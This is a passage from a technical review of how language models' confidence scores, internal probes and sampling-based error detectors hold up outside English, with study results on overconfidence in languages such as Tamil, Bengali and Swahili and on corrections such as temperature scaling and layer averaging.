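Zhou and colleagues treat this result as an outlier, arguing that the English wording of the check made the model respond to the check itself rather than to the Bengali solution. But the score fell along with accuracy, which would be very unlikely if the model had ignored the solution. A model may be better at judging a finished Bengali solution than its token probabilities suggest. P(True) did much worse on the short factual answers, with an ECE of 19.2% in English and 42.4% in Japanese, so this advantage may be limited to mathematics.

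### Confidence that falls half as far as accuracy

Du and colleagues studied decision models, which return a probability for each of a fixed set of options, such as which tool to use or whether a request is harmful. Calibration has direct practical consequences for these models because other software acts on the probability without a person reading the answer. The 25 models they tested have 26 to 57 billion parameters and come from the top of a public ranking in November 2026.

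The models answered the same questions in English and 13 other languages, about 25,600 questions in total. The table shows how average accuracy and confidence in eight of the other languages differed from those in English. The last column shows the increase in overconfidence, calculated before the other two columns were rounded.

| Language | Accuracy | Confidence | Growth in overconfidence |
|---|---|---|---|
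| Tamil | −7.8 | −5.0 | +2.7 |
| Swahili | −7.3 | −3.9 | +3.5 |
| Thai | −5.0 | −2.4 | +2.7 |
| Hindi | −4.8 | −2.9 | +2.0 |
| Arabic | −4.1 | −1.8 | +2.3 |
| Chinese | −2.2 | −1.0 | +1.2 |
| German | −1.7 | −0.9 | +0.8 |
| Malay | −1.6 | −1.3 | +0.3 |
| Average of all 13 | −3.5 | −1.8 | +1.6 |

Every model was less accurate in every other language than in English. Confidence also fell, but only about half as much. Overconfidence grew in 301 of the 325 combinations of model and language, including all 25 models in Arabic, Swahili and Thai. Even the models that were underconfident in English shifted toward overconfidence. For Malay, the change could be due to chance.

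These effects are much smaller than those Zhou and colleagues found. On the English versions of these questions, confidence exceeded accuracy by an average of 0.4 points, so calibration is still fairly good in Swahili, where the gap was 3.5 points larger. Over the full set of tasks, ECE was 7.2% in English, 9.5% in Tamil and Swahili, and 9.8% in Thai. Du and colleagues' models are larger and newer, and their developers trained them specifically to return useful probabilities.

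The results differed widely between tasks. On reasoning tasks, accuracy and confidence both fell by 1.4 points. On knowledge questions, accuracy fell by 6.5 points and confidence by 3.3. On safety tasks, such as recognising toxic text, accuracy fell by 4.3 points and confidence by 1.3. Overconfidence grew by 8.4 points on Tamil knowledge questions and by 11.6 points on Swahili safety tasks. An English calibration test would therefore be unreliable for a model that filters harmful text in other languages.

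The source of the translations affects calibration as well as accuracy. Overconfidence grew by 1.9 points on human translations but did not grow on the translations that Du and colleagues made with a language model. The averages in the table include both kinds, so they may be too low for text that people write.

### One threshold in two languages

To measure the practical effect, Du and colleagues chose for each model the lowest confidence threshold at which accepted English answers were 95% accurate. They then applied it to the other languages. Accuracy among accepted answers averaged 92.6% across the 13 languages, with 90.6% in Swahili and 90.0% in Tamil.

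The table converts the Tamil results into counts for a service that receives 1,000 questions. The counts are approximate because they come from averages over the 25 models.

| | English questions | Tamil, English threshold | Tamil, own threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted answers | 862 | 800 | 600 |
| Right answers accepted | 819 | 720 | 570 |
| Wrong answers accepted | 43 | 80 | 30 |
| Withheld answers | 138 | 200 | 400 |
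| Accuracy of accepted answers | 95% | 90% | 95% |

With the English threshold, the service withholds more answers in Tamil than in English but still lets through nearly twice as many errors. Its designers would not notice unless they checked Tamil answers separately.

A higher threshold restores 95% accuracy, but it withholds twice as many answers as before. It withholds 50 more wrong answers and 150 more right ones. In Swahili, too, only about 62% of answers pass a threshold set for 95% accuracy. The average for all 13 languages is 73%, compared with 85% in English.

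This loss of coverage occurs because there are more wrong Tamil answers to remove and confidence is worse at identifying them, with an AUROC of 85.3% compared with 89.5% for the same questions in English. Finding the right threshold also requires marked answers in the language. With 200 marked Tamil answers, accuracy on the remaining questions reached 94.5%.

Whether a service should accept this tradeoff depends on what happens to withheld questions. If a Tamil speaker reviews them, the higher threshold doubles the reviewer's work. If the service declines to answer them, four in ten Tamil questions get no reply.

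### The language and the base model

Developers make decision models by further training an existing general model, which Du and colleagues call the base model. Thirteen of the 25 decision models are based on Gemma 4, eight on Qwen3.8 and two on Qwen3.5. The other two combine a Gemma model with a Qwen model.

Across the 325 combinations, language accounted for 60% of the variance in accuracy loss and the base model for 34%. Most of the base model's share came from base models being weak in different languages, not from one being worse in every language. Differences between models with the same base accounted for only 3%.

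The difference between base models is clearest in Tamil, where models based on Qwen3.8 lost an average of 15.4 points of accuracy and those based on Gemma 4 lost 4.0. In German, the losses were 1.3 and 1.9 points. One developer built a model on each base, and these lost 15.0 and 3.0 points in Tamil. Tamil web text is limited for every developer, so scarcity alone cannot explain a fourfold difference. How the base models' developers used the available text must matter a great deal.

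The increase in overconfidence outside English depended less on the base model, which accounted for 20% of its variance. Language accounted for 42%, and differences between models with the same base for 22%. Models with the same base can evidently have quite different calibration. The ranking's top model, for example, became 2.4 points more overconfident outside English, while another model with the same base became only 0.1 points more overconfident and had the highest accuracy of all 25 models.

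The lag also existed before this further training. Gemma 4 was then 2.8 points less accurate outside English than in English, but its confidence was almost the same (0.2 points higher).

The models tested all have downloadable weights, and all but a few come from two model families. Each test has at most 100 questions per language, so results for a single task and language are imprecise. The pattern across the 325 combinations is much more reliable than any single result.

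### Sending doubtful questions to a larger model

Some services save money by having a small model answer first and sending the questions it answers least confidently to a larger one. If the small model's confidence falls less than its accuracy in a low-resource language, speakers of that language would get the larger model less often than they need it.

Hossen, Rahman and colleagues (2026), in *Who Pays for Efficient Inference?*, tested this in English, Bengali, Hindi and Urdu. They used three multiple-choice tests and three pairs of models, each with a small model of 1 to 1.7 billion parameters and a larger one of 3 to 4 billion. They measured confidence as the difference in probability between the top two options. They then pooled the questions from all four languages and sent the half with the lowest confidence to the larger model.

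| Language | Share sent to the larger model | Accuracy, pooled ranking | Accuracy, equal share for each language |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 44% | 61.1% | 62.5% |
| Hindi | 51% | 51.9% | 51.6% |
| Urdu | 52% | 47.9% | 47.6% |
| Bengali | 53% | 49.1% | 48.5% |

The small models were more confident in English, so fewer English questions went to the larger model. On average, this made accuracy in English 1.4 points lower than if the same share of questions in each language had gone to the larger model. Accuracy in the other three languages was 0.3 to 0.6 points higher, but still 9 to 13 points below English.

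The shares vary a lot around these averages. English had the smallest share in five of the nine combinations of test and model pair, Bengali in three and Urdu in one. With Qwen3 on reading comprehension, the shares of the most and least favoured languages differed by 30 points. A service could therefore disadvantage Bengali speakers with one pair of models and favour them with another.

The type of question mattered more than the language. On reading comprehension and topic classification, choosing which questions to send by confidence gave 1.4 to 5.6 points higher accuracy than sending the same number at random. On a hard test of knowledge and reasoning, only one of the three model pairs gained accuracy, by 1.1 points. On that test, among the small models' most confident fifth of answers, 63% were wrong for Qwen3, 77% for Gemma 3 and 86% for Llama 3.2. These models are very small, so the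 result may not apply to larger ones.

### When models are overconfident in low-resource languages

Calling models overconfident in low-resource languages can mean that their confidence exceeds their accuracy there, or that this gap is larger than in English. Across all tasks, 19 of the 25 models Du and colleagues tested were overconfident in Tamil and 18 in English. The average gap was 2.6 points in Tamil and 0.7 in English, so the languages differ mainly in how overconfident the models are.

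On multiple-choice questions, the first meaning does not hold for some models. LLaMA 3 was underconfident in most languages and close to calibrated in Bengali, Swahili and Yorùbá, while Aya was badly overconfident in every language. The second meaning holds for most of Du and colleagues' results and for LLaMA 3's results in those three languages, but the excess grows by only a few points.

Both meanings fit LLaMA 3's written answers, the setting closest to a chatbot, where accuracy collapsed in Bengali but the average token probability stayed the same. However, the evidence comes from one 8-billion-parameter model, and a different way of measuring its confidence on the same maths problems gave a much smaller error. Average token probabilities will probably fail to flag doubtful answers in languages the model handles badly. Developers who use option probabilities from a recent model can expect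 a modest shift, except on tasks such as judging toxicity in Swahili.

Models' confidence scores separate right from wrong answers less well outside English, and this pattern is more consistent than overconfidence. AUROC, which measures this separation, was lower outside English for all eight of Zhou and colleagues' model families, and on average in all 13 of Du and colleagues' languages. Lowering every confidence score by the same amount would correct average overconfidence but not change the ranking, so confident errors would still rank above many right answers.

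## Signals of error inside the model

As a language model processes a question, each of its layers computes several thousand numbers, called activations, for every token and passes them to the next layer. The model converts only the last layer's activations into probabilities for the next token. The activations could therefore separate right answers from wrong ones even where the probabilities do so poorly. If the activations differ between LLaMA 70B's correct Bengali answers and wrong ones like "Harbor Beach", a program could use the difference to flag errors.

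### Training a probe

Researchers look for such a difference with a probe, a small classifier that they train on activations. Datta and colleagues first had a model answer about 2,500 questions of one kind in one language and marked each answer right or wrong. They then recorded the activations in the model's final layer as it produced the first token of each answer. They trained a small neural network on a random 80% of the questions to predict the mark from the activations, leaving the language model unchanged, and measured the network's AUROC on the other 20%.

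The simplest kind of probe needs only one equation:

$$\hat p = \sigma(v_1h_1 + v_2h_2 + \dots + v_dh_d + b)$$

Here $h_1$ to $h_d$ are the activations, $\hat p$ is the predicted chance that the answer is right, and the function $\sigma$ converts any number into one between 0 and 1. Training adjusts the weights $v$ and the constant $b$ until right answers tend to score high and wrong ones low. Datta and colleagues' network adds a layer of 256 units between the activations and the prediction.

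A probe that scores well shows that the activations contain information related to correctness, but not what that information is. Suppose a model is usually right about places in the United States and wrong about places in India. A probe could then do well just by detecting which country a question is about. It would still flag errors on similar questions but might fail on a new subject.

### Comparing repeated answers

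Sampling methods test whether a model's answers disagree when it is asked the same question many times, and they require no access to activations. Datta and colleagues collected 20 randomly sampled answers to each question, plus one main answer generated without random variation.

The version of SelfCheckGPT used in the study compares wording. It estimates each word's probability from the 20 samples, then uses those estimates to calculate the probability of the main answer. If the main answer is "Harbor Beach" and those words appear in only one sample, the method rates the answer as doubtful.

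Semantic entropy compares meanings instead. A separate program groups the samples that mean the same thing, so that "Mertzon" and "The capital is Mertzon" count as one answer. The method adds up the probabilities within each group to get $P(C_k)$ and calculates the entropy:

$$H = -\sum_k P(C_k)\log_2 P(C_k)$$

If 10 of the 20 equally probable samples are "Harbor Beach", 5 are "Albemarle" and 5 are "Mertzon", the groups have probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25, and the entropy is 1.5 bits. The entropy would be zero if all 20 samples gave the same answer, whether "Mertzon" or "Harbor Beach", so neither method can detect an error that the model makes every time.

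### Detection in Bengali

Datta and colleagues tested the probe and both sampling methods on four models and five sets of questions. The table shows how the four-model averages changed between English and Bengali. The first column of results gives the models' own accuracy and the others give AUROC, all in percent. For each language, the probe and samples came from that language.

| Questions | Accuracy | Probe | SelfCheckGPT | Semantic entropy |
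|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capitals | 77 → 28 | 79 → 74 | 74 → 66 | 71 → 61 |
| Countries | 78 → 28 | 84 → 82 | 76 → 64 | 77 → 70 |
| Official languages | 81 → 31 | 83 → 82 | 65 → 66 | 68 → 66 |
| Science exams | 61 → 42 | 80 → 66 | 59 → 54 | 62 → 56 |
| Humanities exams | 66 → 42 | 79 → 62 | 58 → 53 | 61 → 56 |

On the three sets about places, average accuracy fell by about 50 points, but the probe's average AUROC fell by at most 5. Wrong answers in Bengali can evidently still be detected from the activations. The change in AUROC varied by model. On capitals, it fell by 11 points for LLaMA 70B, the largest model, and rose by 1 for Mistral 24B.

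To compare the two drops, Datta and colleagues defined a measure called TPHR (task performance to hallucination ratio):

$$\mathrm{TPHR} = \log_{10}\frac{|\text{accuracy in English} - \text{accuracy in the other language}|}{|\text{AUROC in English} - \text{AUROC in the other language}|}$$

For the Bengali capitals, accuracy drops by an average of 49 points and detection by 5, which gives a ratio of 9.8 and a TPHR of 0.99. A TPHR of zero means that accuracy and detection changed by the same number of points, and a TPHR of 1 means that accuracy changed ten times as much as detection.

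TPHR ignores the direction of each change. On German questions about countries, the probe's AUROC rose by 6 points, and a 6-point fall would have given the same TPHR. The measure is also unstable when detection barely changes. Mistral 24B has one of the highest values, 1.71 for Bengali capitals, because its accuracy fell by 51 points and the probe's AUROC changed by 1. When Datta and colleagues averaged over 20 random splits of the questions, the AUROC difference was half a point. That would double the ratio, although the difference is well within the variation between splits.

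Equal drops in accuracy and AUROC are not equally serious, because chance is 25% for accuracy on the exams and 50% for AUROC. On the humanities questions, the models' accuracy fell from 41 points above chance to 17, and the probe's AUROC fell from 29 points above chance to 12, a 59% loss for both. On the science questions, accuracy lost 53% of its lead over chance and the probe lost 47%. Detection therefore held up much better than accuracy on facts about places, but hardly better on exam questions.

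One possible reason is that the questions about places are repetitive, so a probe can learn which kinds of place or answer usually go with errors. Exam questions vary more, and their answers are only letters. A probe might also learn to recognise correct answers that were marked wrong for their spelling, which would raise its AUROC without helping it find real errors.

Datta and colleagues suggest instead that detection is easier than answering because a detector chooses between only two options. They found that Mistral 24B's probabilities for the first token of a capital were much more spread out in Urdu than in English (an entropy of 1.76 compared with 0.33), while the probes' outputs were about equally decisive in every language they tested. A decisive probe can still be wrong, so this finding does not explain why detection stays accurate. Having only two options also does not explain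 the exam results, where the detector had the same two.

The probes had the highest average AUROC in every language, but each had the advantage of training on about 2,000 labeled answers in that language, while the sampling methods needed none. Both sampling methods did poorly on the exams, even in English. This may be because the models had to add a 20-word explanation to the letter they chose, and explanations vary in wording and content even when the letter stays the same.

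### Confidence at each layer

A probe needs training, but it is possible to read a confidence score from a middle layer without any. Zhou and colleagues applied the model's own final step, which converts activations to token probabilities, to every layer. If $\mathbf{h}_\ell$ stands for the activations in layer $\ell$ and $W$ for the weights of that final step, then

$$\mathbf{p}_\ell = \mathrm{softmax}(W\mathbf{h}_\ell)$$

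gives the probabilities that the model would produce if it stopped at layer $\ell$. (Softmax converts a list of numbers into probabilities that add up to 1.) Zhou and colleagues took the answer that the model finally chose and traced its probability back through the layers. The answer and its accuracy stay the same throughout, and only the confidence changes.

On exam questions in English, calibration improved with each layer through the last. In most other languages, it was best at somewhat earlier layers, starting around layer 24 of 32 in LLaMA 3 and layer 26 of 32 in Aya, and then got worse. Calibration peaked earlier for most languages in all eight model families and in a 70-billion-parameter LLaMA.

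The analysis was repeated on LLaMA 3's written maths solutions, using the average difference in probability between the top two tokens as the model's confidence. The table shows the expected calibration error (ECE) at the last layer and at the best layer.

| Language | Accuracy | ECE, last layer | ECE, best layer | Best layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 64% | 18.0% | 11.9% | 29 |
| German | 55% | 26.2% | 9.9% | 29 |
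| Japanese | 45% | 36.9% | 6.2% | 28 |
| Thai | 41% | 42.7% | 9.0% | 27 |
| Bengali | 18% | 66.0% | 1.6% | 23 |

The large improvement in Bengali may be only weak evidence that layer 23 contains a better sign of error. The best layer comes earlier in languages where accuracy is lower. If confidence grows from layer to layer, its average must pass the model's accuracy at some layer, and ECE can be very low there even if every answer gets a similar score. A model that is right 18% of the time would reach that point sooner than one that is right 55% of the time. Picking the best of 32 layers after seeing the results also makes the improvement look larger than it would be on new questions.

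AUROC is a better test because it ignores the overall level of confidence. On a separate set of exam questions, switching from the last layer to the best single layer raised LLaMA 3's AUROC from 64% to 71% but lowered Aya's from 68% to 67%. The earlier layer separates right from wrong answers better in LLaMA 3, while in Aya it mainly makes the level of confidence more suitable.

Zhou and colleagues attribute the pattern to English-centred training. In their account, the middle layers represent meaning in a way many languages share, and the later stages of training adapt the last layers to English output, which harms confidence in other languages. They note that only English lacks the early peak and that LLaMA 3, whose later training was mostly in English, has the largest calibration gap.

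They present this explanation as consistent with their data but did not test it by changing the training. Aya doesn't fit it well, because it has the early peak despite its broader training. Another possible explanation is that uncertainty about the format of the reply enters in the last layers. Researchers could distinguish between the two by training the same model with different amounts of non-English text in the later stages of training and checking whether the peak moves.

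### Detectors trained in another language

Detectors are easier to train in English, because few low-resource languages have thousands of marked model answers, but Datta and colleagues found that detectors trained in English mostly did not work in other languages. They used a second kind of probe, which reads the output of the final layer's attention mechanism (the part that combines information from different tokens). On questions about capitals, its average AUROC in Bengali was 71% after training in Bengali and 56% after training in English. In Urdu, it was 70% after training in Urdu and 52% after training in English, which is almost no better than chance. A single probe trained on all five languages scored 71% in Bengali and 67% in Urdu.

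They explain the failure with a hypothetical example in which each activation is a single number. In English, wrong answers have activations around −5 and right answers around 5. In Urdu, wrong answers are around 10 and right answers around −10. A probe could separate the two groups almost perfectly in either language, but one trained on English would misclassify nearly every Urdu answer because the signal has the opposite sign.

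Kyriakou, Ulmer and Titov (2026) had more success in *Shared Doubt*. They trained a simple probe on a model's answers to French questions and tested it in five other languages, without training on any marked answers from those languages. The probe averages the activations from all layers, using weights learned during training. The table shows AUROC for Qwen3 8B with the probe applied to the last token of the answer, alongside results for probes trained on the test language itself.

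| Test language | General questions, French probe | General questions, own probe | Exam questions, French probe | Exam questions, own probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 82% | 83% | 74% | 77% |
| English | 70% | 78% | 72% | 76% |
| Polish | 73% | 82% | 75% | 79% |
| Russian | 80% | 79% | 72% | 80% |
| Japanese | 64% | 87% | 72% | 79% |

The French probe beat chance in every language and worked nearly as well on Spanish as the Spanish probe did. Kyriakou and colleagues report that transfer weakens as languages become less similar, though on the general questions it was better for Russian than for English. Performance on those questions fell 23 points in Japanese, where the grading is also less reliable because the GPT-4.1 judge rejected more correct answers.

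The French probe was not clearly better than token probabilities at separating correct answers from incorrect ones. On the general questions, the average probability of an answer's tokens had an AUROC of 81% in Spanish, 79% in Russian and 81% in Japanese. The probe's main advantage was calibration, with an ECE of 16% to 20% in these languages, compared with 56% to 62% for token probabilities. But its calibration was also unreliable, and its ECE on the Russian exam questions was 42%. Kyriakou and colleagues found that calibration carried over best between languages in which the model had similar accuracy, which suggests that it may carry over poorly to low-resource languages.

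Kyriakou and colleagues acknowledge that all six of their languages have plenty of text online, and they expect the probe to do worse in languages with less. Xiao, Chan and colleagues (2025) come closer to that case in *Analyzing LLMs' Knowledge Boundary Cognition Across Languages*, which covers eight languages, including Khmer and Lao. Their main test uses pairs of questions such as "When did OpenAI release ChatGPT?" and "When did Google release ChatGPT?", where the second has a false premise. For each language and layer, they trained a linear probe on activations at the end of the question to tell the two kinds of question apart.

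In layer 19 of Qwen2.5-7B, the best layer, a probe trained on English classified 89% of English questions and 79% of Khmer questions correctly, compared with 50% for guessing. Transfer was worst in the early layers and weakened again towards the final layers. Probes trained on Khmer transferred more evenly to the other languages than probes trained on English did.

Xiao and colleagues then tried to remove the difference between languages. The simplest method, shifting one language's activations so that their average matched the other's, recovered much of the lost accuracy. A second method used the same questions in two languages to find the matrix that best converts activations in one language into those of the other. This almost closed the gap between a transferred probe and one trained on the language itself. For Qwen2.5-14B, the best result in Khmer was 88.2%, from a probe trained on Malay.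 The conversion requires translated questions but no marked answers in Khmer.

The three studies differ in almost every part of their design.

| Study | Training language | What the probe predicts | Activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Datta and colleagues | English | Whether the model's answer is right | Final layer, first token of the answer |
| Kyriakou and colleagues | French | Whether the model's answer is right | Weighted average of all layers, end of the question or answer |
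| Xiao and colleagues | Each of eight languages | Whether the question has a false premise | Each layer separately, end of the question |

The choice of layer probably explains much of the disagreement. At the first token of an answer, the final layer is about to produce the start of a name in a particular script, so its activations should differ greatly between English and Urdu. Datta and colleagues chose this layer because earlier work had found no benefit from other layers, but they did not choose it with transfer between languages in mind. Kyriakou and colleagues found that removing middle layers made their probe worse, while removing some later ones improved its results in new languages.

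The exam results of Datta and colleagues fit this explanation. In these exams, the first token is a letter from A to D in every language. A probe trained in English had an average AUROC of 62% on Bengali science questions and 60% on humanities questions, compared with 64% and 62% for a probe trained in Bengali. The English-trained probe therefore did almost as well, although neither probe was good. A more direct check would be to train a middle-layer probe on English questions about capitals and test it in Bengali.

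A probe for false premises only has to detect something odd about a question, such as Google and ChatGPT appearing together. It does not predict whether the model will give a wrong answer to an ordinary question with no false premise, such as "What is the capital of Irion County?" The success in Khmer therefore shows that one kind of warning sign transfers, but not that a detector of factual errors would.

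Transfer also depends on the model. In *CrossHallu*, Alansari, Alkhorasani and Luqman (2026) trained detectors on six models' answers to 772 English questions and tested them on the same questions in Arabic. The detectors use summaries of how activations change between layers, attention patterns and token probabilities. AUROC in Arabic was 78% for Phi-4-mini and 73% for Aya, close to the results of detectors trained in Arabic. For ALLaM and SILMA, two models specialised in Arabic, it was 51% and 43%, which is roughly chance or worse, although a detector trained in Arabic reached 79% for SILMA. A developer would therefore have to test transfer for each model.

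There is little evidence from African languages. *MultiHaluDet* (Alvi, Sayeedi and Sayeedi, 2026) reports an AUROC of 98% in English, 96% in French, 89% in Bengali and 79% in Amharic for a detector that reads Mistral 7B's activations. Mistral was given right and wrong answers that another model had translated from English. The results therefore measure how well its activations separate true from false text that it reads, which may differ from how well they reveal mistakes in its own answers. The paper also does not make clear whether the detector had training examples in each language, so the apparent decline with the amount of text available is not evidence about transfer between languages.

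### From an internal signal to a warning

Like token probabilities, these signals reach users only if a system displays them. Xiao and colleagues found a wide gap between the signals and the model's answers. An English-trained probe classified 79% of Khmer questions correctly, but the chat version of the same model dealt properly with only 8% of the false-premise questions in Khmer and fewer than 1% in Lao.

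When Xiao and colleagues added a hint that the question might contain a false premise, the model's score rose from 20% to 44% in Vietnamese but only from 8% to 12% in Khmer. They conclude that models underuse information they already contain. However, the hint is new information, and the test included only questions with false premises. A model that rejected every question after such a hint would have scored 100%, so the test should also have included questions with true premises and counted how many the model rejected.

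A system could instead run a probe on every answer and show a warning when the score is low. This requires access to the activations, which most outside developers who use commercial models don't have. Even a detector that works almost as well in Bengali as in English would not protect Bengali users equally. The table shows the expected results for 1,000 answers in each language, based on the average accuracy and AUROC that Datta and colleagues found on questions about capitals. The calculation assumes that the probe's scores for right and wrong answers follow bell curves of equal width, and sets the threshold in each language so that the system flags 80% of wrong answers.

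| | English | Bengali |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers with a warning | 184 of 230 | 576 of 720 |
| Right answers with a warning | 295 of 770 | 132 of 280 |
| Answers without a warning | 521 | 292 |
| Accuracy of answers without a warning | 91% | 51% |

An English speaker could reasonably rely on an answer without a warning, but for a Bengali speaker such an answer would be right only about half the time, because the model makes far more errors in Bengali. A stricter threshold would make the unflagged Bengali answers more reliable, but it would also flag more answers, and the system already flags seven in ten.

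## Experiments that change training or correct confidence

Most studies so far compare finished models, which differ in training text, size and design all at once. Experiments that change one thing at a time give better evidence about causes, and some also yield a remedy.

### Instruction tuning

After a model has learned from raw text, developers usually train it on example requests with good replies, a step called instruction tuning. In *Investigating the Multilingual Calibration Effects of Language Model Instruction-Tuning*, Huang, Lu and colleagues (2026) examined how this step affects confidence in languages that the examples don't cover. They tuned three models with 2 to 8 billion parameters on three public sets of examples in high-resource languages. They tested the models on two sets of exam questions, Global-MMLU in 42 languages and MMLU-ProX in 29. The table shows Global-MMLU results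 for two models tuned on the OpenHermes set. The last column shows results with label smoothing, a variant of the training.

| Model and language | Accuracy, before → after | ECE before | ECE after | ECE after, with smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 (2B), English | 46% → 53% | 3% | 31% | 5% |
| Gemma 2 (2B), Bengali | 30% → 33% | 7% | 37% | 5% |
| Gemma 2 (2B), Amharic | 27% → 28% | 7% | 19% | 8% |
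| Llama 3.1 (8B), English | 60% → 63% | 2% | 7% | 1% |
| Llama 3.1 (8B), Bengali | 38% → 38% | 3% | 9% | 3% |
| Llama 3.1 (8B), Amharic | 29% → 30% | 6% | 6% | 5% |

After tuning, Gemma's accuracy in Bengali rose by 3 points, but its calibration error rose by 30 points. The models became overconfident, and in Yorùbá their confidence rose while their accuracy stayed the same. Tuning in one language can therefore raise a model's confidence in another without adding knowledge.

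But the damage was about as large in English and smaller in Amharic. So instruction tuning looks like a general cause of overconfidence, and these results do not explain why calibration is usually worse outside English.

The effect also depends on the test. On MMLU-ProX, where questions have up to ten options, average accuracy rose by as much as 12 points after tuning. With two of the three tuning sets, Mistral 7B's ECE on this test fell from 15% to about 13%.

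### Label smoothing

In ordinary training, the target gives 100% probability to the token that actually comes next. The model can always reduce its training error a little by becoming more certain, even when it is already nearly sure. Label smoothing replaces the target with a softer one:

$$t_k = (1-\beta)\,y_k + \frac{\beta}{K}$$

Here $y_k$ is 1 for the correct token and 0 for the others, $K$ is the number of tokens in the vocabulary, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the smoothing. With $\beta = 0.1$ and a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, the correct token has a target probability of just over 90% and every other token has a target of one in a million. Training therefore no longer rewards the model for pushing the correct token's probability towards 100%.

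With OpenHermes, smoothing removed nearly all of the added calibration error and lowered Gemma's and Llama's average accuracy by 0.2 points or less. It helped much less with Alpaca, another tuning set, where Llama's average ECE fell only from 16% to 13%. For Mistral 7B tuned on Alpaca, smoothing raised ECE in Amharic from 14% to 20% at a strength of 0.1 and to 32% at 0.2.

Du and colleagues also tried label smoothing. In their Gemma 4 runs, overconfidence grew by 1.8 points outside English with smoothing and by 1.1 without it. They call this a worsening, but the 0.7-point difference is below their own 1-point threshold for noise.

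The main advantage of label smoothing is that it needs no data in the low-resource language. However, a developer has to apply it during training, so it cannot help someone using a finished model. Checking for failures like the Amharic one also still requires marked answers in each language.

### Temperature scaling

Temperature scaling corrects a finished model. A model computes a score $z_i$ for each option and converts the scores into probabilities. The correction divides every score by the same number $T$, the temperature, before the conversion:

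$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

A temperature above 1 makes the probabilities more even, and one below 1 makes them more extreme. Suppose a model gives four options probabilities of 64%, 16%, 16% and 4%. A temperature of 2 has the same effect as taking the square root of each (0.8, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2) and rescaling them to add up to 100%, which gives 44%, 22%, 22% and 11%.

Temperature scaling keeps the model's top option the same, so its answers and accuracy do not change. It also does little to separate right answers from wrong ones across questions, because it lowers confidence in both. Two questions can occasionally swap places in the confidence ranking if one has its remaining probability concentrated on a single rival option and the other has it spread out. When Zhou and colleagues applied one temperature to LLaMA 3 in all languages, the model's AUROC was 64% before and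 after.

Researchers choose a temperature by trying many values on questions with known answers and keeping the one that fits best. Du and colleagues did this with 500 items in each language, then measured ECE on the remaining items. The table shows the average over 13 languages other than English.

| Decision models | No correction | Temperature from English | Temperature from the language itself |
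|---|---|---|---|
| All 25 | 4.1% | 3.8% | 2.9% |
| Based on Gemma 4 (13) | 4.0% | 3.0% | 2.4% |
| Based on Qwen3.8 (8) | 4.6% | 3.1% | 2.4% |
| Based on Qwen3.5 (2) | 4.8% | 13.6% | 8.9% |
| Gemma–Qwen combinations (2) | 2.3% | 2.6% | 2.1% |

The English temperature overcorrected the models, which went from 2.7 points overconfident on average to 2.1 points underconfident. This is odd because, on matched questions, the models are more overconfident outside English and should need a stronger correction there. The reason may be that the temperature test also included questions that differ between languages, such as those from local exams.

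Despite the overshoot, the English temperature still reduced ECE for most models. In Tamil, average ECE fell from 5.0% to 3.9% with the English temperature and to 2.7% with Tamil's own.

Temperature scaling seriously harmed calibration only in the two models based on Qwen3.5, where even a temperature fitted to the language itself gave a higher ECE than no correction. A temperature of 1 changes nothing, so a search that minimised ECE could have left these models at about 4.8%. The fitting procedure evidently optimised something other than ECE. A developer who compared ECE before and after the correction would have caught the problem.

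Fifty marked items per language were too few to help, leaving ECE at 4.1%, while 100 brought it down to 3.5% and 200 to 3.2%. Having people mark 500 answers would cost about $1,250 at the cost per answer estimated earlier. Belebele already supplies reading questions with known answers in 122 language varieties. But a Lao-language health service would need marked answers to health questions, because a temperature that suits one kind of question may not suit another.

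A single temperature for all languages is a poor substitute for a separate one for each language. In tests by Zhou and colleagues, it reduced Aya's ECE from 24% to 15%, because Aya is overconfident in every language tested, but raised LLaMA 3's from 22% to 23%.

### Averaging earlier layers

Zhou and colleagues turned their finding about better-calibrated earlier layers into a correction called LACE (Language-Aware Confidence Ensemble). For each language, they use marked questions to find the set $G$ of layers with a lower ECE than the last layer, and then average the probabilities from those layers:

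$$\mathbf{p} = \frac{1}{|G|}\sum_{\ell \in G} \mathbf{p}_\ell$$

They can then apply a temperature fitted to that language. The model's answer still comes from the last layer.

On new exam questions, LACE cut ECE from 22% to 6% for LLaMA 3 and from 24% to 11% for Aya. Adding temperature scaling brought both below 5%. The published ECE values for these models appear to overweight small groups, so the Brier score is a safer measure of the gain.

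| Source of confidence | LLaMA 3, Brier | LLaMA 3, AUROC | Aya, Brier | Aya, AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last layer | 0.230 | 64% | 0.305 | 68% |
| Last layer, isotonic regression | 0.226 | 63% | 0.220 | 68% |
| One set of layers for all languages | 0.202 | 74% | 0.238 | 69% |
| LACE | 0.205 | 73% | 0.227 | 68% |
| LACE with temperature | 0.197 | 73% | 0.219 | 68% |

Isotonic regression is a more flexible way to correct confidence than temperature scaling. It maps each confidence level to the accuracy observed near that level, while ensuring that a higher raw confidence never gets a lower corrected one.

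Using earlier layers helped LLaMA 3 in a way that adjusting the temperature could not, because those layers separate its right and wrong answers better than the last layer does. One shared set of layers worked as well as a separate set for each language. Aya's problem was mostly the level of its confidence, and isotonic regression on its last layer worked about as well as LACE with a temperature. The comparison did not test the last layer with a separate temperature for each language, so it is unclear how much of LACE's lower ECE depends on using several layers.

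On written maths solutions, LACE halved LLaMA 3's average ECE outside English, from 38% to 19%, but raised it in English from 15% to 18%. On short factual answers, the improvement outside English was smaller, from 26% to 21%. A system that used LACE should probably keep the last layer for English.

Zhou and colleagues used 1,000 marked questions per language. The layers LACE chose with 500 questions had an 88% overlap with those it chose with 1,000, but with 100 questions the overlap was only 51%. They consider 1,000 attainable for many languages, which is reasonable for multiple-choice questions. Like a probe, LACE also needs access to the model's activations.

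### Adding Tamil to the training data

Correcting a model's confidence does not fix its wrong answers. To see whether training could, Du and colleagues ran 81 fine-tuning experiments on Gemma 4, Qwen3.8 and Qwen3.5, the base models of the decision models they had tested. In most runs, they used 24,000 multiple-choice items and trained a small add-on to the model instead of all its parameters. The table shows how many points lower accuracy was in Tamil than in English on the same questions.

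| Training data | Gemma 4 | Qwen3.5 | Qwen3.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.9 | 16.3 | 21.4 |
| English only | 4.6 | 15.3 | 19.6 |
| English with 2,000 Tamil items | 4.8 | 12.3 | 13.9 |
| English with 8,000 Tamil items | 5.4 | 10.8 | 11.9 |
| Other developers' decision models (average) | 4.0 | 4.6 | 15.4 |

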